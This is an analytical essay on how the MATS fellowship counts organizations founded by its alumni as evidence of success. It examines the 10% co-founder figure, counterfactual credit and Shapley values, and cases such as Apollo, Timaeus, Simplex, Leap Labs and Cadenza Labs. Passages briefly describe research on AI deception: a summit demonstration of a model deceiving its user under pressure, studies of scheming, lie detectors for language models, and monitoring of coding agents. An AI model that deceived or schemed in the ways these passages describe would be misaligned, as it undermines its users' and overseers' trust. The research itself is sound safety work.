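# Organizations founded by alumni as evidence that AI safety fellowships work

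## What the fellowships count and what the count is meant to show

People in AI safety use technical research, policy work and security to try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many enter the field through a fellowship, a program lasting weeks or months that gives newcomers a mentor, money and colleagues. Most fellows then look for a job, a grant or a place in a doctoral program. A minority start organizations, which the fellowships cite to applicants and donors as evidence that their programs work.

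MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security) is the largest of these fellowships. It began in Berkeley in late 2021 as SERI MATS and later expanded to London. Fellows usually spend twelve weeks on a research project under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. MATS offers the January 2027 cohort $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension of six to twelve months get one. By September 2026, MATS counted 631 participants.

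### Which organizations MATS names

MATS has counted new organizations among its intended results for nearly as long as the program has existed. In May 2023, a MATS text by co-director Ryan Kidd listed new alignment organizations among the results the program was aiming for and gave two examples, Jessica Rumbelow's Leap Labs and Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) An early profile, Foresight Institute's *MATS Research*, has a third entry, "a new MIRI division". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much older than MATS, so "founded" could already include starting a team within an existing institute.

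After five cohorts, the list had grown to nine organizations, which MATS named on its fundraising page: Apollo Research, Atla, Athena, Cadenza Labs, the Center for AI Policy, Leap Labs, PRISM Eval, Simplex and Timaeus. They do quite different kinds of work. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behavior, while Timaeus does mathematical research on how neural networks develop during training. The Center for AI Policy did advocacy, and PRISM Eval built an automated system that attacks models to find their weak points.

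The list has changed since then. In autumn 2025, the call for applications to MATS 9.0, the ninth program, named Apollo, Atla, Timaeus and Leap Labs from the old list and added Theorem and Workshop Labs. A few months later, in the call for Summer 2026, MATS restored Simplex and dropped Atla. In August 2026, when MATS announced a residency for experienced researchers, it mentioned only Apollo and Resolution. Only Apollo appears in every version. MATS gives no reasons for the changes, and any single change is weak evidence because the lists are only examples. A name can drop out because the organization closed or because MATS wanted a shorter list.

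Resolution shows how an organization gets onto the list. It is a large nonprofit that Timaeus set up with researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. One of the seven members of its founding team, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, is a MATS alumnus. That makes Resolution alumni-founded in the ordinary sense that at least one founder once took part in the fellowship. The scientist in charge is Geoffrey Irving, who had already led work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Coefficient Giving, which gave Resolution $160 million, calls it "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Calling it alumni-founded is also accurate, but a reader who knows Resolution only from the MATS announcement will probably picture a few former fellows starting out on their own. Timaeus has also merged into Resolution, so adding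 Resolution to the list doesn't mean there is one more separate organization than before.

### How to read the 10%

Since autumn 2025, MATS has given a percentage along with the names of organizations its alumni founded. In the MATS 9.0 call, it reported that 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded "active AI safety/security start-ups". The percentage has stayed the same since, but its description has varied. In an appeal to donors, Kidd wrote that 10% had founded "orgs or teams", which is a much broader category. The Summer 2026 call on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the figure as "around 10%" of alumni and omitted both the graduation date and the word "active", but the version MATS (2025) sent to an academic mailing list included both. For Autumn 2026, MATS kept the pre-2025 limit in a mailing but left it off the founding figure on the forum. These differences look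 more like loose copy-editing than design, and the version with both qualifications is the one to use.

Even the strict version is easy to misread, because the 10% is a share of people. If 300 alumni graduated before the cut-off, for example, 10% would be 30 co-founders. If each organization had two or three of these alumni among its founders, they would account for only 10 to 15 organizations. Reading "10%" as one new organization for every ten fellows would then overstate the number of organizations by a factor of two or three.

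For a donor the difference is money. Kidd puts the cost of an additional fellow at $40,800. At a 10% co-founder share that is about $408,000 per co-founder, but on the invented figures it comes to between $0.8 million and $1.2 million per organization. (This charges the whole cost of the fellowship to founding, which is unfair to everything else the fellows do, and it also gives MATS all the credit, which is too generous.)

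The count can also be too low, because a person who founds several organizations counts once. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval and is now founding a second company, WeaveMind. Kay Kozaronek co-founded Cadenza Labs, then helped build Catalyze Impact, an incubator that aims to start new organizations, and now works on a third venture, AI Safety Connect.

In 2026 MATS also began to publish a count of ventures, saying that alumni have founded more than 30 "initiatives". The Autumn 2026 call gives this count alongside a total of 527 alumni. The 10% figure would then mean about 53 people, a little under two per initiative. That is plausible, but the two figures may not cover the same things. An initiative need not be a start-up, and MATS does not say that all of them are still active.

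The limit to pre-2025 graduates is reasonable because starting an organization takes time. But a steady 10% from one call to the next doesn't show steady output, because MATS is describing the same cohorts again. In the Winter 2027 call of August 2026, MATS moved the cut-off for its employment figure to graduates before 2026, and that figure fell from 80% to 75%. The 10% figure, on the next line, has no cut-off date. If it now covers all 631 alumni, it means about 63 founders, and recent cohorts have been founding organizations at the old rate or better. MATS may instead have carried the figure over from the year before, in which case it adds no new information.

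The word "active" excludes organizations that have closed, which is honest, but it also hides how many there were, so readers cannot calculate a survival rate from the published share. MATS does not define the word either, so a company that still operates but has moved from safety to another business might count.

MATS decides for itself which organizations count as safety organizations. The boundary is unclear even to alumni. In a 2024 MATS survey of graduates of its first four programs, one respondent who ticked "working/interning on AI capabilities" (work that makes AI more powerful) described the job as "AI safety-boosting startups". The wider field does not agree on the boundary either. A commenter on Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders were not the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Many in the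 field regard those companies as a source of the danger, so including them would make the count larger but much harder to present as a success.

A full list of the foundings behind the 10% would settle most of this, but MATS offers only examples in its calls and testimonials on its home page. MATS also doesn't explain in the calls how it arrived at the share. It may have used its alumni surveys. The 2024 survey drew 72 answers, 46% of the alumni it covered. Some reported foundings in free-text answers, and the selection MATS published includes Apollo, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. A 2025 survey drew 123 answers. In its analysis, MATS describes the respondents as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. If the 10% rests on answers like these, the true share could well be lower, though the problem is smaller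 if staff keep their own register of alumni.

Thirty-six MATS scholars stayed on for the extension that ran from April to July 2024. About five months later, MATS heard back from 18 of them, one of whom had co-founded an organization, Decode Research. That is 6% of those who answered, or 3% of the whole group if none of the others founded anything, within half a year. A single case can't confirm or refute a rate of 10% over a longer period. The scholars' plans may be more informative. Of the 16 who filled in a survey at the end of the extension, almost all aimed to join an existing safety organization, and the few who wrote about founding one worried about steady funding and better-resourced competitors. Decode Research is on none of the lists of names above, so MATS knows of at least one founding that it does not advertise.

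### Why a new organization is supposed to matter

A founder might count for more than another alumnus with a job because a new organization can create jobs for others. Fellowships may train more people than existing groups can pay, leaving some waiting for jobs. MATS raises this concern on its fundraising page and replies that alumni have started organizations that "absorb further talent". This is a claim about field capacity, meaning how much useful safety work the field can carry out, including the jobs and mentoring it can offer.

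Apollo is the clearest case of the mechanism. It has grown to around forty people and has hired MATS alumni, and Hobbhahn, himself a former fellow, has returned to MATS as a mentor. Timaeus illustrates another part of the argument, that a new organization can pursue research nobody else is doing. It was built around developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training.

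Kidd made a general argument for creating more organizations when he recommended a $15,000 grant to Catalyze Impact on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. He wrote that more organizations would use the talent that programs like MATS produce, build a sector that tests and audits AI models, and support neglected lines of research. He also disclosed his own interest, since helping to create organizations is part of how MATS plans to have an effect, and funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve.

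In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd put numbers on the shortage. Applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. Kidd wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but at 1.25-fold a year it would be only about six times larger. Tenfold growth would take 1.33-fold a year, which is not far above the current rate. Hundredfold growth would take 1.78-fold a year, which is close to the growth in applications from would-be fellows.

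The gap between the growth rates is real, but its cause is unclear. A lack of organizations would produce it, as would a lack of senior people to supervise newcomers or an influx of weaker applications. Kidd argues that training programs and founders are the main constraint, though he admits that the essay is less well substantiated than he would like. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, the page for a track it opened to founders in autumn 2026, relies on much the same diagnosis.

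An organization can add a great deal of research capacity and still do little for the next cohort of fellows. Resolution aims for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which is a lot of jobs in a small field. But its founders do not currently plan to recruit people so early in their careers that they need substantial mentoring, and they concede that this may hurt these people's prospects. They also name a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams as one of the field's bottlenecks and expect that their own hiring may make it worse, since Resolution may hire people who would otherwise have started the next organization.

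### Others who count the same successes

Incubators have a more direct claim than fellowships to the organizations they cite, because their purpose is to help people found organizations. Catalyze Impact counts organizations and presents eleven of them. Its entry for Wiser Human, which studies the limits of AI control, lists two founders, a website, a city and a probable legal form. An outsider can use such a list to check which organizations still exist, which is impossible with a percentage of alumni. The incubator and fellowship counts can also overlap. Kidd expected many of Catalyze's participants to be MATS alumni, and a company started by one of them could appear in both counts.

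Funders also count successes. Manifund gives individuals budgets to award as grants, which it calls regranting, and argues in *Regranting in 2026* that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its best example is Timaeus, which got its initial funding, $143,000, from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023. Manifund treats the grant as though it had bought shares in a start-up. By that measure, the stake would have grown 53-fold since Resolution's $160 million, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million regranting budget to date. This method measures how much a later funder was willing to pay rather than any effect on safety.

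Manifund considers how much its own contribution changed, an adjustment missing from the 10% figure. It rates its $335,000 for Apollo as less exciting because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

Some of the same people are behind both sets of claims. Kidd was one of the four regrantors who funded Timaeus. Another was Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had mentored Hoogland and Hobbhahn at MATS and also gave to Apollo. Tristan Hume, a donor who cited the founding of Apollo in praising MATS, was also one of Apollo's regrantors.

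## Apollo Research and Timaeus: what the founders say the fellowship changed

Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland were in the same MATS cohort in the winter of 2022–23, and each was running a new organization before the end of 2023. According to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, the cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors and spent six weeks online, then two months together in Berkeley. A program that short can't account for most of the work of building either organization, but it could have affected whether the founders started them at all.

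### How Apollo began

Apollo Research launched at the end of May 2023 with a starting team of eight. Its launch announcement described plans to detect deception in AI models by testing their behavior and studying their internal workings. At MATS, Hobbhahn had worked on the closely related topic of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' goals but does not. Apollo had some initial funding but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. In June, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $1,535,480, slightly more than the gap (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*).

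On the MATS home page, Hobbhahn writes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who want to do similar research and whom you also enjoy working with. At MATS he could learn what the others were working on, get to know them and watch their research progress "without having to commit to anything in particular". Outside a fellowship, two people usually have to start a project to find out whether they work well together, and backing out is awkward. Fellows are already in the same building for other reasons, so they can get to know potential cofounders before starting a project with them.

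It is believable that the founders benefited from the other fellows, because alumni in general rate their peers highly too. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, and 63% had met a research collaborator. But if the benefit came from the other fellows, any program that gathered the same people for two months might have done as well.

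In its launch announcement, Apollo said it expected its unusually large starting team to work well because many members had worked together before. Some of them may have done so at MATS, but neither the announcement nor Hobbhahn's testimonial gives the number who met there.

Apollo has since become one of the better-known groups that test AI models. In its first year, it built a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in which a language model under pressure deceived its user. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. Its research has moved from testing current models toward predicting whether future ones will scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own goals. Hobbhahn testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, as he describes in *On Testifying on Misaligned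 AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026). That November, Apollo Research published an account of a four-month pilot in which six evaluators examined the training, testing and internal use of models at OpenAI.

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was changing from a nonprofit project to a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a social purpose, because it thought a nonprofit could not meet the demand for its work at scale. It raised money from investors and reserved board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first. It now offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo had said at its launch that it might make this change and that it worried about the incentives. So a donor who credits MATS with Apollo is partly crediting it with a company that now has a product to sell, which may be a good thing but is not quite what Open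 Philanthropy paid to start.

### How Timaeus began

Before joining MATS, Hoogland earned a master's degree in theoretical physics and co-founded a health-tech start-up. During the program, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organize a conference on singular learning theory in Berkeley in June and July 2023. This mathematical theory of learning, founded by Sumio Watanabe, relates a model's behavior to the geometry of its possible parameter settings. Timaeus says it began planning in June 2023, and it announced itself that October.

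Hobbhahn's mechanism doesn't obviously fit Timaeus. Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, one of his two colleagues on the core team, took the same degree at the University of Amsterdam, so they may well have known each other before MATS. The fellowship's contribution is easier to see in the role of Evan Hubinger, who mentored Hoogland, helped fund Timaeus's first months and became an adviser to it.

Timaeus's central idea came from outside the fellowship. Its launch announcement credits the research agenda to Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Hoogland said the same in a podcast interview, *38.2* (Filan, 2024), calling Murfet "the one who really put forth this agenda". MATS gives more credit to Hoogland, its alumnus. It credits him with developing the agenda of developmental interpretability in its description of the cohort, and on his own page it traces that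 agenda to two conferences he helped organize. But the second conference, in Oxford, was planned for November 2023, a month after Timaeus had announced its launch with the agenda already in place.

Both accounts may be partly right, since developmental interpretability is one branch of a larger effort to apply singular learning theory to alignment. But without MATS, Murfet would still have had the theory and students to work on it.

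In February 2024, Timaeus had enough money to last until October and was paying well below the usual rates in the field. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,557,000, which Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* dates to January 2025. Murfet gave up a tenured post that year to direct the research. Even so, in January 2026 Timaeus was hiring contractors for jobs tied to grants of six months to a year.

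Later in 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which was at first called Sequent. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus. Timaeus had worked under its own name for less than three years, but its research continues with much more money.

### Four answers about what would have happened

The 2024 MATS alumni survey has the most direct evidence on what the program changed. Its 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni surveyed, had taken part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. The founders were answering a catch-all question about "other impactful outcomes", for which MATS's first example was founding an alignment organization. Sixteen people answered, and most of the answers MATS published include the respondent's view of what the program had contributed.

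| Organization | Would it have existed without MATS? | Did MATS bring it forward? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | No | Not stated |
| Timaeus | Something like its research agenda probably would have | By more than a year |
| Cadenza Labs | Probably not | Not stated |
| PRISM Eval | Possibly not | By more than six months, and with much higher quality |

Each of these counts as one organization, but the program's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it) varies greatly between them. If an organization that works for six years would never have existed without MATS, the program caused all six years of its work. If it would have started anyway one year later and closed on the same date, the program caused about one year. The Timaeus answer mostly describes this second case, acceleration.

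"Probably" and "possibly" can likewise be turned into probabilities. I invented the numbers here, and readers with other intuitions can change them. I assume a 95% chance that Apollo would not have existed without MATS, 70% for Cadenza Labs, 30% for PRISM Eval and 20% for Timaeus. I count six years for each organization, but if PRISM Eval or Timaeus would have been founded anyway, I credit MATS only with speeding it up, by half a year for PRISM Eval or a year for Timaeus.

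- Apollo: 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 years
- Cadenza Labs: 0.70 × 6 = 4.2 years
- PRISM Eval: 0.30 × 6 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 2.15 years
- Timaeus: 0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 1 = 2.0 years

The total is about 14 years of work out of a possible 24, equivalent to 2.3 organizations instead of four. With more skeptical percentages (70%, 50%, 15% and 10%), it drops to about 10 years, or 1.7 organizations. If the founders are even roughly right, MATS caused a good deal of work that nobody would otherwise have done, though perhaps only half of the four organizations' total.

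This arithmetic wrongly treats all years and organizations as equal. Apollo is much larger than Cadenza Labs ever was, so if the years were weighted by staff, most of the total would rest on one sentence from one Apollo respondent. Timing also matters, because if Apollo had started a year later, it would have missed the 2023 summit and, with less of a track record, might not have been the group that tested o1. But someone else might have done some of that work. When Apollo launched, it had to explain how it differed from ARC Evals, an older group that also tested models for dangerous abilities.

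Six years is too long for Timaeus, which was independent for under three, so a year's head start was more than a third of its independent life. The head start may also have been worth more than a year of ordinary work if Timaeus needed a record of results before anyone would build Resolution around it. The respondent's statement that "something like this agenda" would probably have appeared is about the research, and Murfet might have pursued that research in a mathematics department without anyone founding an organization. If so, MATS contributed more to the organization than to the ideas, and the 20% is too low.

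The survey answers are not very precise. One respondent, who had organized two conferences on singular learning theory, chose "probably no version of this would have happened otherwise" but also said that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months, perhaps because the two conferences had different histories. MATS also loses some information by combining answers when it reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" means 70%, the share of these respondents who owe their publication to MATS could be anywhere from 23% to 55%.

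### How far to trust the founders

The founders have reasons to speak well of MATS. Hobbhahn is now a mentor there, and Kidd, who helped to fund Timaeus, also edited the survey report. But alumni did feel able to criticize the program. When MATS asked about negative effects, one wrote that the experience had been slightly negative overall, and another doubted whether being drawn into technical research had been a good thing. The Timaeus answer begins "Very hard to say". Hoogland is much warmer on the MATS home page, where he divides his life into before and after the program, but he is describing his own career. The modest claim about the organization is more credible because it accompanies a strong claim about the career.

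Hindsight is harder to correct for than gratitude, because a founder remembers how the team met but cannot observe the other ways it might have met. Before MATS, Hobbhahn had taken part in AI Safety Camp, another program for newcomers, and received a grant for independent research from the Long-Term Future Fund. He had also worked part-time at the research group Epoch, according to his Effective Altruism Forum profile. He was therefore well placed to meet co-founders elsewhere. He also left MATS in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when governments and donors were becoming much more interested in testing AI models. Still, Apollo came out of MATS rather than AI Safety Camp or the grant, which is some evidence that the fellowship made a difference.

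If the 72 responses represent a 46% response rate, about 85 alumni did not respond. A founder who thought MATS had made no difference would have had little reason to fill in a form about its impact. MATS also published only a selection of the outcomes respondents entered, and it doesn't explain how it chose them. All four founders' answers in the selection give the program some credit.

The most serious doubt concerns selection. MATS tries to admit people who will do well, and such people do well elsewhere too. Hoogland had already co-founded a company, and Hobbhahn lists among his past work founding a program that connects newcomers with senior AI experts. A 10% share of co-founders among alumni would not show whether 1% or 9% of alumni would have founded something without MATS.

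Admission to MATS has also become much harder. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd gave an acceptance rate of 33% for Summer 2022, the first program with open applications, and 4.3% for Summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). If MATS is any good at choosing applicants, later cohorts should produce more founders even if the program teaches them nothing.

MATS may not be good at choosing founders, though. A critic in the same thread thought the quality of the median participant had been falling for several cohorts, because applicants increasingly aim at whatever MATS measures and MATS increasingly measures machine-learning skill. Kidd disagreed, citing rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding-test scores, but accepted that a falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the question. Mentors' views on founding ability in particular are known for only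 one cohort, winter 2023–24, when MATS had them assess 56 fellows. They judged that 16%, about nine people, could found a new safety research organization. The mentors had already worked with the fellows by then, so the figure doesn't distinguish the ability fellows arrived with from what they learned.

Kidd answers the objection that great founders would succeed anyway by pointing to Y Combinator, the best-known start-up accelerator (a program that gives young companies money and advice), which has produced some great companies. He adds that extra help is unlikely to do harm. The comparison is weak, because Y Combinator also chooses among many applicants, and its founders might have succeeded anyway too. He argues more convincingly that some able people lack access to the offices where grantmakers and influential researchers spend their time, and that a program can let them in. For example,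 he says that without a workshop the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure held in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow. The argument about access fits Timaeus, whose first funders included Hoogland's mentor, but it fits Hobbhahn less well because he already had a research grant before he arrived.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed

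Better evidence would come from comparing alumni with applicants whom MATS nearly admitted. If MATS ranks applicants by score and takes everyone above a line, the people just above and just below it are almost equally promising, and which side they fall on is close to luck. Some years later, a researcher could use public records to count how many people in each group had founded an organization. A survey would be less reliable because grateful alumni are more likely to answer it. If 10% of those just above the line had founded one and 6% of those just below, the program's effect on people near the line would be about four percentage points. The 2024 survey doesn't allow this comparison because it covered only alumni.

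Founding an organization is rare, so it is hard to measure a fellowship's effect by comparing applicants who were barely admitted with those who just missed. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a founding rate of 10% from one of 5%, by the usual statistical standard, a study needs about 430 people on each side of the admissions cutoff. MATS has had 631 participants in total, and most of them were presumably not borderline. If 10% of fellows founded something, against 2% of those who just missed, about 140 people on each side would be enough, which might be possible after several cohorts. Otherwise, several fellowships would have to pool their records or study a more common outcome, such as working in AI safety.

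Some rejected applicants will apply again and get in, or join another fellowship, which shrinks the measured difference. The result would apply only to borderline applicants. A donor paying for a few more places needs to know that result, but it reveals little about Hobbhahn, who may not have been borderline.

Economists have made this kind of comparison for business accelerators. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), Juanita González-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee studied Start-Up Chile, a government program that gives new companies cash and shared office space, and some of them entrepreneurship training. They compared companies just above and below the program's cut-offs. They found no evidence that cash and office space alone improved performance, but companies that also got the training did significantly better.

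MATS provides money, an office and close supervision. By analogy with the companies in Chile, the supervision might matter most, but those companies applied with their founders already in place. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, MATS helped most by letting a founding team form, and a study of existing companies can't test that.

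## Simplex, Leap Labs and Cadenza Labs: shared credit and what became of the organizations

Simplex also began with two people who wanted to work together, but they came through different programs. Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, was a MATS scholar. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, was an affiliate at PIBBSS, which brings researchers who study intelligence in natural systems into AI safety and supports its affiliates for six to twelve months at $6,000 to $10,000 a month. Both programs can therefore claim credit for Simplex, and PIBBSS's claim is at least as strong as MATS's.

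### Who can claim Simplex

Simplex studies AI models with computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how well anyone can predict a system's future from its past. Shai described the first experiment in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a post from spring 2024. The team trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on strings of the letters A, B and C generated by a simple process with three hidden states. An observer who knew the process but saw only the letters would usually be unsure which state it was in, so would assign a probability to each. The three probabilities add up to one, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal.

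The theory implied that a network trained only to predict the next letter would keep track of these beliefs. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the network's internal activations (64 numbers at each step) to the three probabilities, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which inputs went with which beliefs, the regression put everything at the center of the triangle, so the method alone had not produced the fractal. Shai acknowledged that the test was small and said he did not know how the result would carry over to realistic models.

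Several parties helped pay for this work. Shai began it on a Lightspeed Grant and continued it at PIBBSS, while Riechers was at MATS for part of the time. Simplex was still two people when they asked for more money on Manifund to hire four more for a year. They already had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. PIBBSS lists both funds among its supporters, so either fund could count Simplex twice, as a grantee and as a PIBBSS success.

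MATS says only that its fellows "helped develop" computational mechanics as a research agenda. PIBBSS staff also cite their support for Shai as an example of what their program does well, and Kidd seems to agree. He has named Shai's approach as a highlight of PIBBSS's record, and he considers MATS far from ideal for people who open new lines of research, because it is short and picks fellows to suit established mentors. The paper that followed the post under the same title (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) lists PIBBSS as an affiliation for two of its five authors, Timaeus for another, and MATS for none.

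The founders mentioned neither program when Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, asked why they had left academia to start Simplex. Shai talked about his shock at ChatGPT, and Riechers about his growing unease as neural networks improved, after which he "linked up with Adam". The omission is weak evidence, since the question was about motives, and the Astera Institute, which published the interview, funds Simplex and has no reason to advertise MATS.

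MATS probably did less for Simplex than for Apollo. Riechers already knew the theory, having published more than 15 papers as a physicist, and Shai had started the project with funding from another source. But Riechers turned down a tenure-track post in physics to work on AI, and a fellowship may have made that choice easier.

Simplex has done well since. ML Anthology's *Riechers, Paul M* lists papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS in 2024 and ICML in 2025. Riechers has returned to MATS as a mentor, and Simplex's team is growing with Astera's support. Astera's *Paul Riechers* gives his role as "Simplex co-lead - Obelisk". Obelisk is one of Astera's own programs, so Simplex may now be less of a separate organization than it was.

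### How often fellowships overlap

Shared claims like these are probably common. Of 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both. Among the 218 from MATS, 33 had done another fellowship earlier and 15 later. The other program was most often SPAR, a research program that pairs students with mentors, followed by AI Safety Camp and ARENA, a training course in machine-learning engineering.

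These figures come from one researcher's reading of alumni profiles, and people don't always list every program they attended. Some of the 647 were still in a fellowship and had not yet had time to do another. Both problems make the overlap look smaller than it is. The 218 people from MATS are only about a third of the participants MATS now counts. The sample also covers all fellows, and founders may be more or less likely than others to do several fellowships.

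The overlap between programs should be larger for organizations than for people, because most organizations have more than one founder. If founders were like average fellows, the chance that at least one of two had done several fellowships would be 1 − 0.785², or about 38%. That figure leaves out cases like Simplex, where two programs could claim credit even if each founder had attended only one.

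### Dividing the credit

Suppose that Simplex needed all three of MATS, PIBBSS and one funder to exist. Each can then truthfully claim that Simplex would not exist without it, but adding up the three claims counts one organization three times. This error could lead them to overspend. If Simplex is worth $1 million to donors, each could spend $900,000 on it and believe that it had found a bargain, for a total of $2.7 million.

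The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s, avoids this because the shares always add up to the whole. It is calculated as if the parties joined one at a time, with all the credit going to the party whose arrival makes the organization possible. Each party's share is its average credit over every possible order. If three parties are all necessary, the last to join gets the credit. Each party is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

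If either program would have been enough, as long as somebody paid, then neither MATS nor PIBBSS has any counterfactual impact on its own, because the other would have done the job. Both still have positive Shapley values, because each makes the organization possible in one of the six orders of arrival: MATS when the order is funder, MATS, PIBBSS, and PIBBSS when it is funder, PIBBSS, MATS. In the other four orders, a program is already there when the funder arrives, so the funder gets the credit.

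| | MATS | PIBBSS | Funder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed: counterfactual impact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three needed: Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Either program enough: counterfactual impact | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either program enough: Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

Simplex had several funders, and perhaps one could have replaced another. If there were two interchangeable funders and two interchangeable programs, each of the four could correctly report that Simplex would have existed without it, so their counterfactual impacts would add up to zero even though Simplex exists. The Shapley value would give each a quarter of the credit.

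Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, argued in 2019 that people who want to do good should use Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact. One objection is that each party's share depends on which parties are counted. The founders, Shai and Riechers, were obviously necessary too. Adding them to the three necessary parties in the first example reduces each share from a third to a fifth, although MATS has done the same work. Someone who wants a larger share for MATS can leave the founders out or treat them as one party.

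The counterfactual is still the right question for a single decision. A donor deciding whether to keep MATS open, who knows that PIBBSS will continue regardless, wants to know what would be lost if MATS closed. But if donors judge the two programs separately, find that each is replaceable and close both, they lose Simplex. Shapley values are more useful for checking the field's claims taken together, even if nobody can agree on the exact shares of credit.

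### Leap Labs

Jessica Rumbelow had worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, for years before she came to MATS. She was building AI systems for pathology at the University of St Andrews and wondered what they had learned from their training data. At MATS in 2022, she and another scholar, Matthew Watkins, investigated "glitch tokens", strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made language models behave strangely. According to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*, Vice News covered the work.

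Leap Labs describes the publicity as the step before Rumbelow found funding and started the company with a co-founder, Jugal, in 2023. This supports MATS's claim to credit because she met Watkins there, although she already had her skills and her interest in the subject. A funder also has a claim, since the grant record *Jessica Rumbelow* lists the launch of Leap as the outcome of her seed funding. Open Philanthropy then recommended $230,000, relying mainly on an outside technical adviser, according to its *Leap Labs interpretability research*.

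At its launch, Leap Labs said it was building a "universal interpretability engine". Given a model, preferably with its training data, the engine would explain what the model "knows" in terms a person could follow. Rumbelow had planned from the start to fund long-term research by selling such tools. MATS now describes Leap as a venture-backed company developing interpretability "for knowledge discovery", which means using what models have learned to discover new things about the world.

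This is only a partial break, because Rumbelow had noticed in her pathology work that her models had sometimes learned things she didn't know. The same method might reveal a new sign of disease in one model and a dangerous goal in another. But a customer who pays for the first has little reason to pay for the second, and investors will want Leap to build what customers will buy. Rumbelow was still close to safety research in January 2025, when she co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Apollo, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A count of organizations gives Leap the same weight whichever kind of work it now mostly does.

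### Cadenza Labs

Cadenza Labs has changed its staff more than its purpose. Four MATS alumni founded it as NotodAI Research, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported them from April to September 2023. They wanted to find out what a language model believes, regardless of its output. They started with contrast-consistent search, a method that looks inside the model for a signal that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation, without needing labels for which one is true. If the signal tracked truth, it could expose a model that was lying.

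By late 2023 the group had run out of money. It asked on Manifund for enough to pay four people for three months, or preferably five for six months. It admitted that it had mostly produced drafts, that engineering had taken longer than planned, and that it had received little feedback on its research agenda. It hoped to post a full paper by the end of the year.

The group got only a small part of the sum. It reported on Manifund that the grant had covered travel, food and lodging for two people at an office in Berkeley, along with some computing and conference costs. The research still continued. Three SPAR students worked on a paper about improving these unsupervised methods, which was accepted to an ICML workshop.

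Cadenza has become better known since then. In 2025, its researchers Kieron Kretschmar, Walter Laurito and Sharan Maiya, together with Samuel Marks, released Liars' Bench, a set of tests for language model lie detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* lists Laurito and Kretschmar among the invited speakers, alongside researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They also shared their datasets for *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on the same problem.

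In summer 2026 Cadenza ran a lie-detection contest with a group at Northeastern University and the funder Schmidt Sciences. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and the organizers infer belief from the knowledge the model consistently shows when nothing pushes it to lie. They scored each detector by how reliably it rated lies as more suspicious than honest statements, on data its makers had not seen. Nineteen teams entered, according to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, and the prizes totaled $50,000. EleutherAI, a research group that built the first version of Cadenza's software with Cadenza in 2023, also competed.

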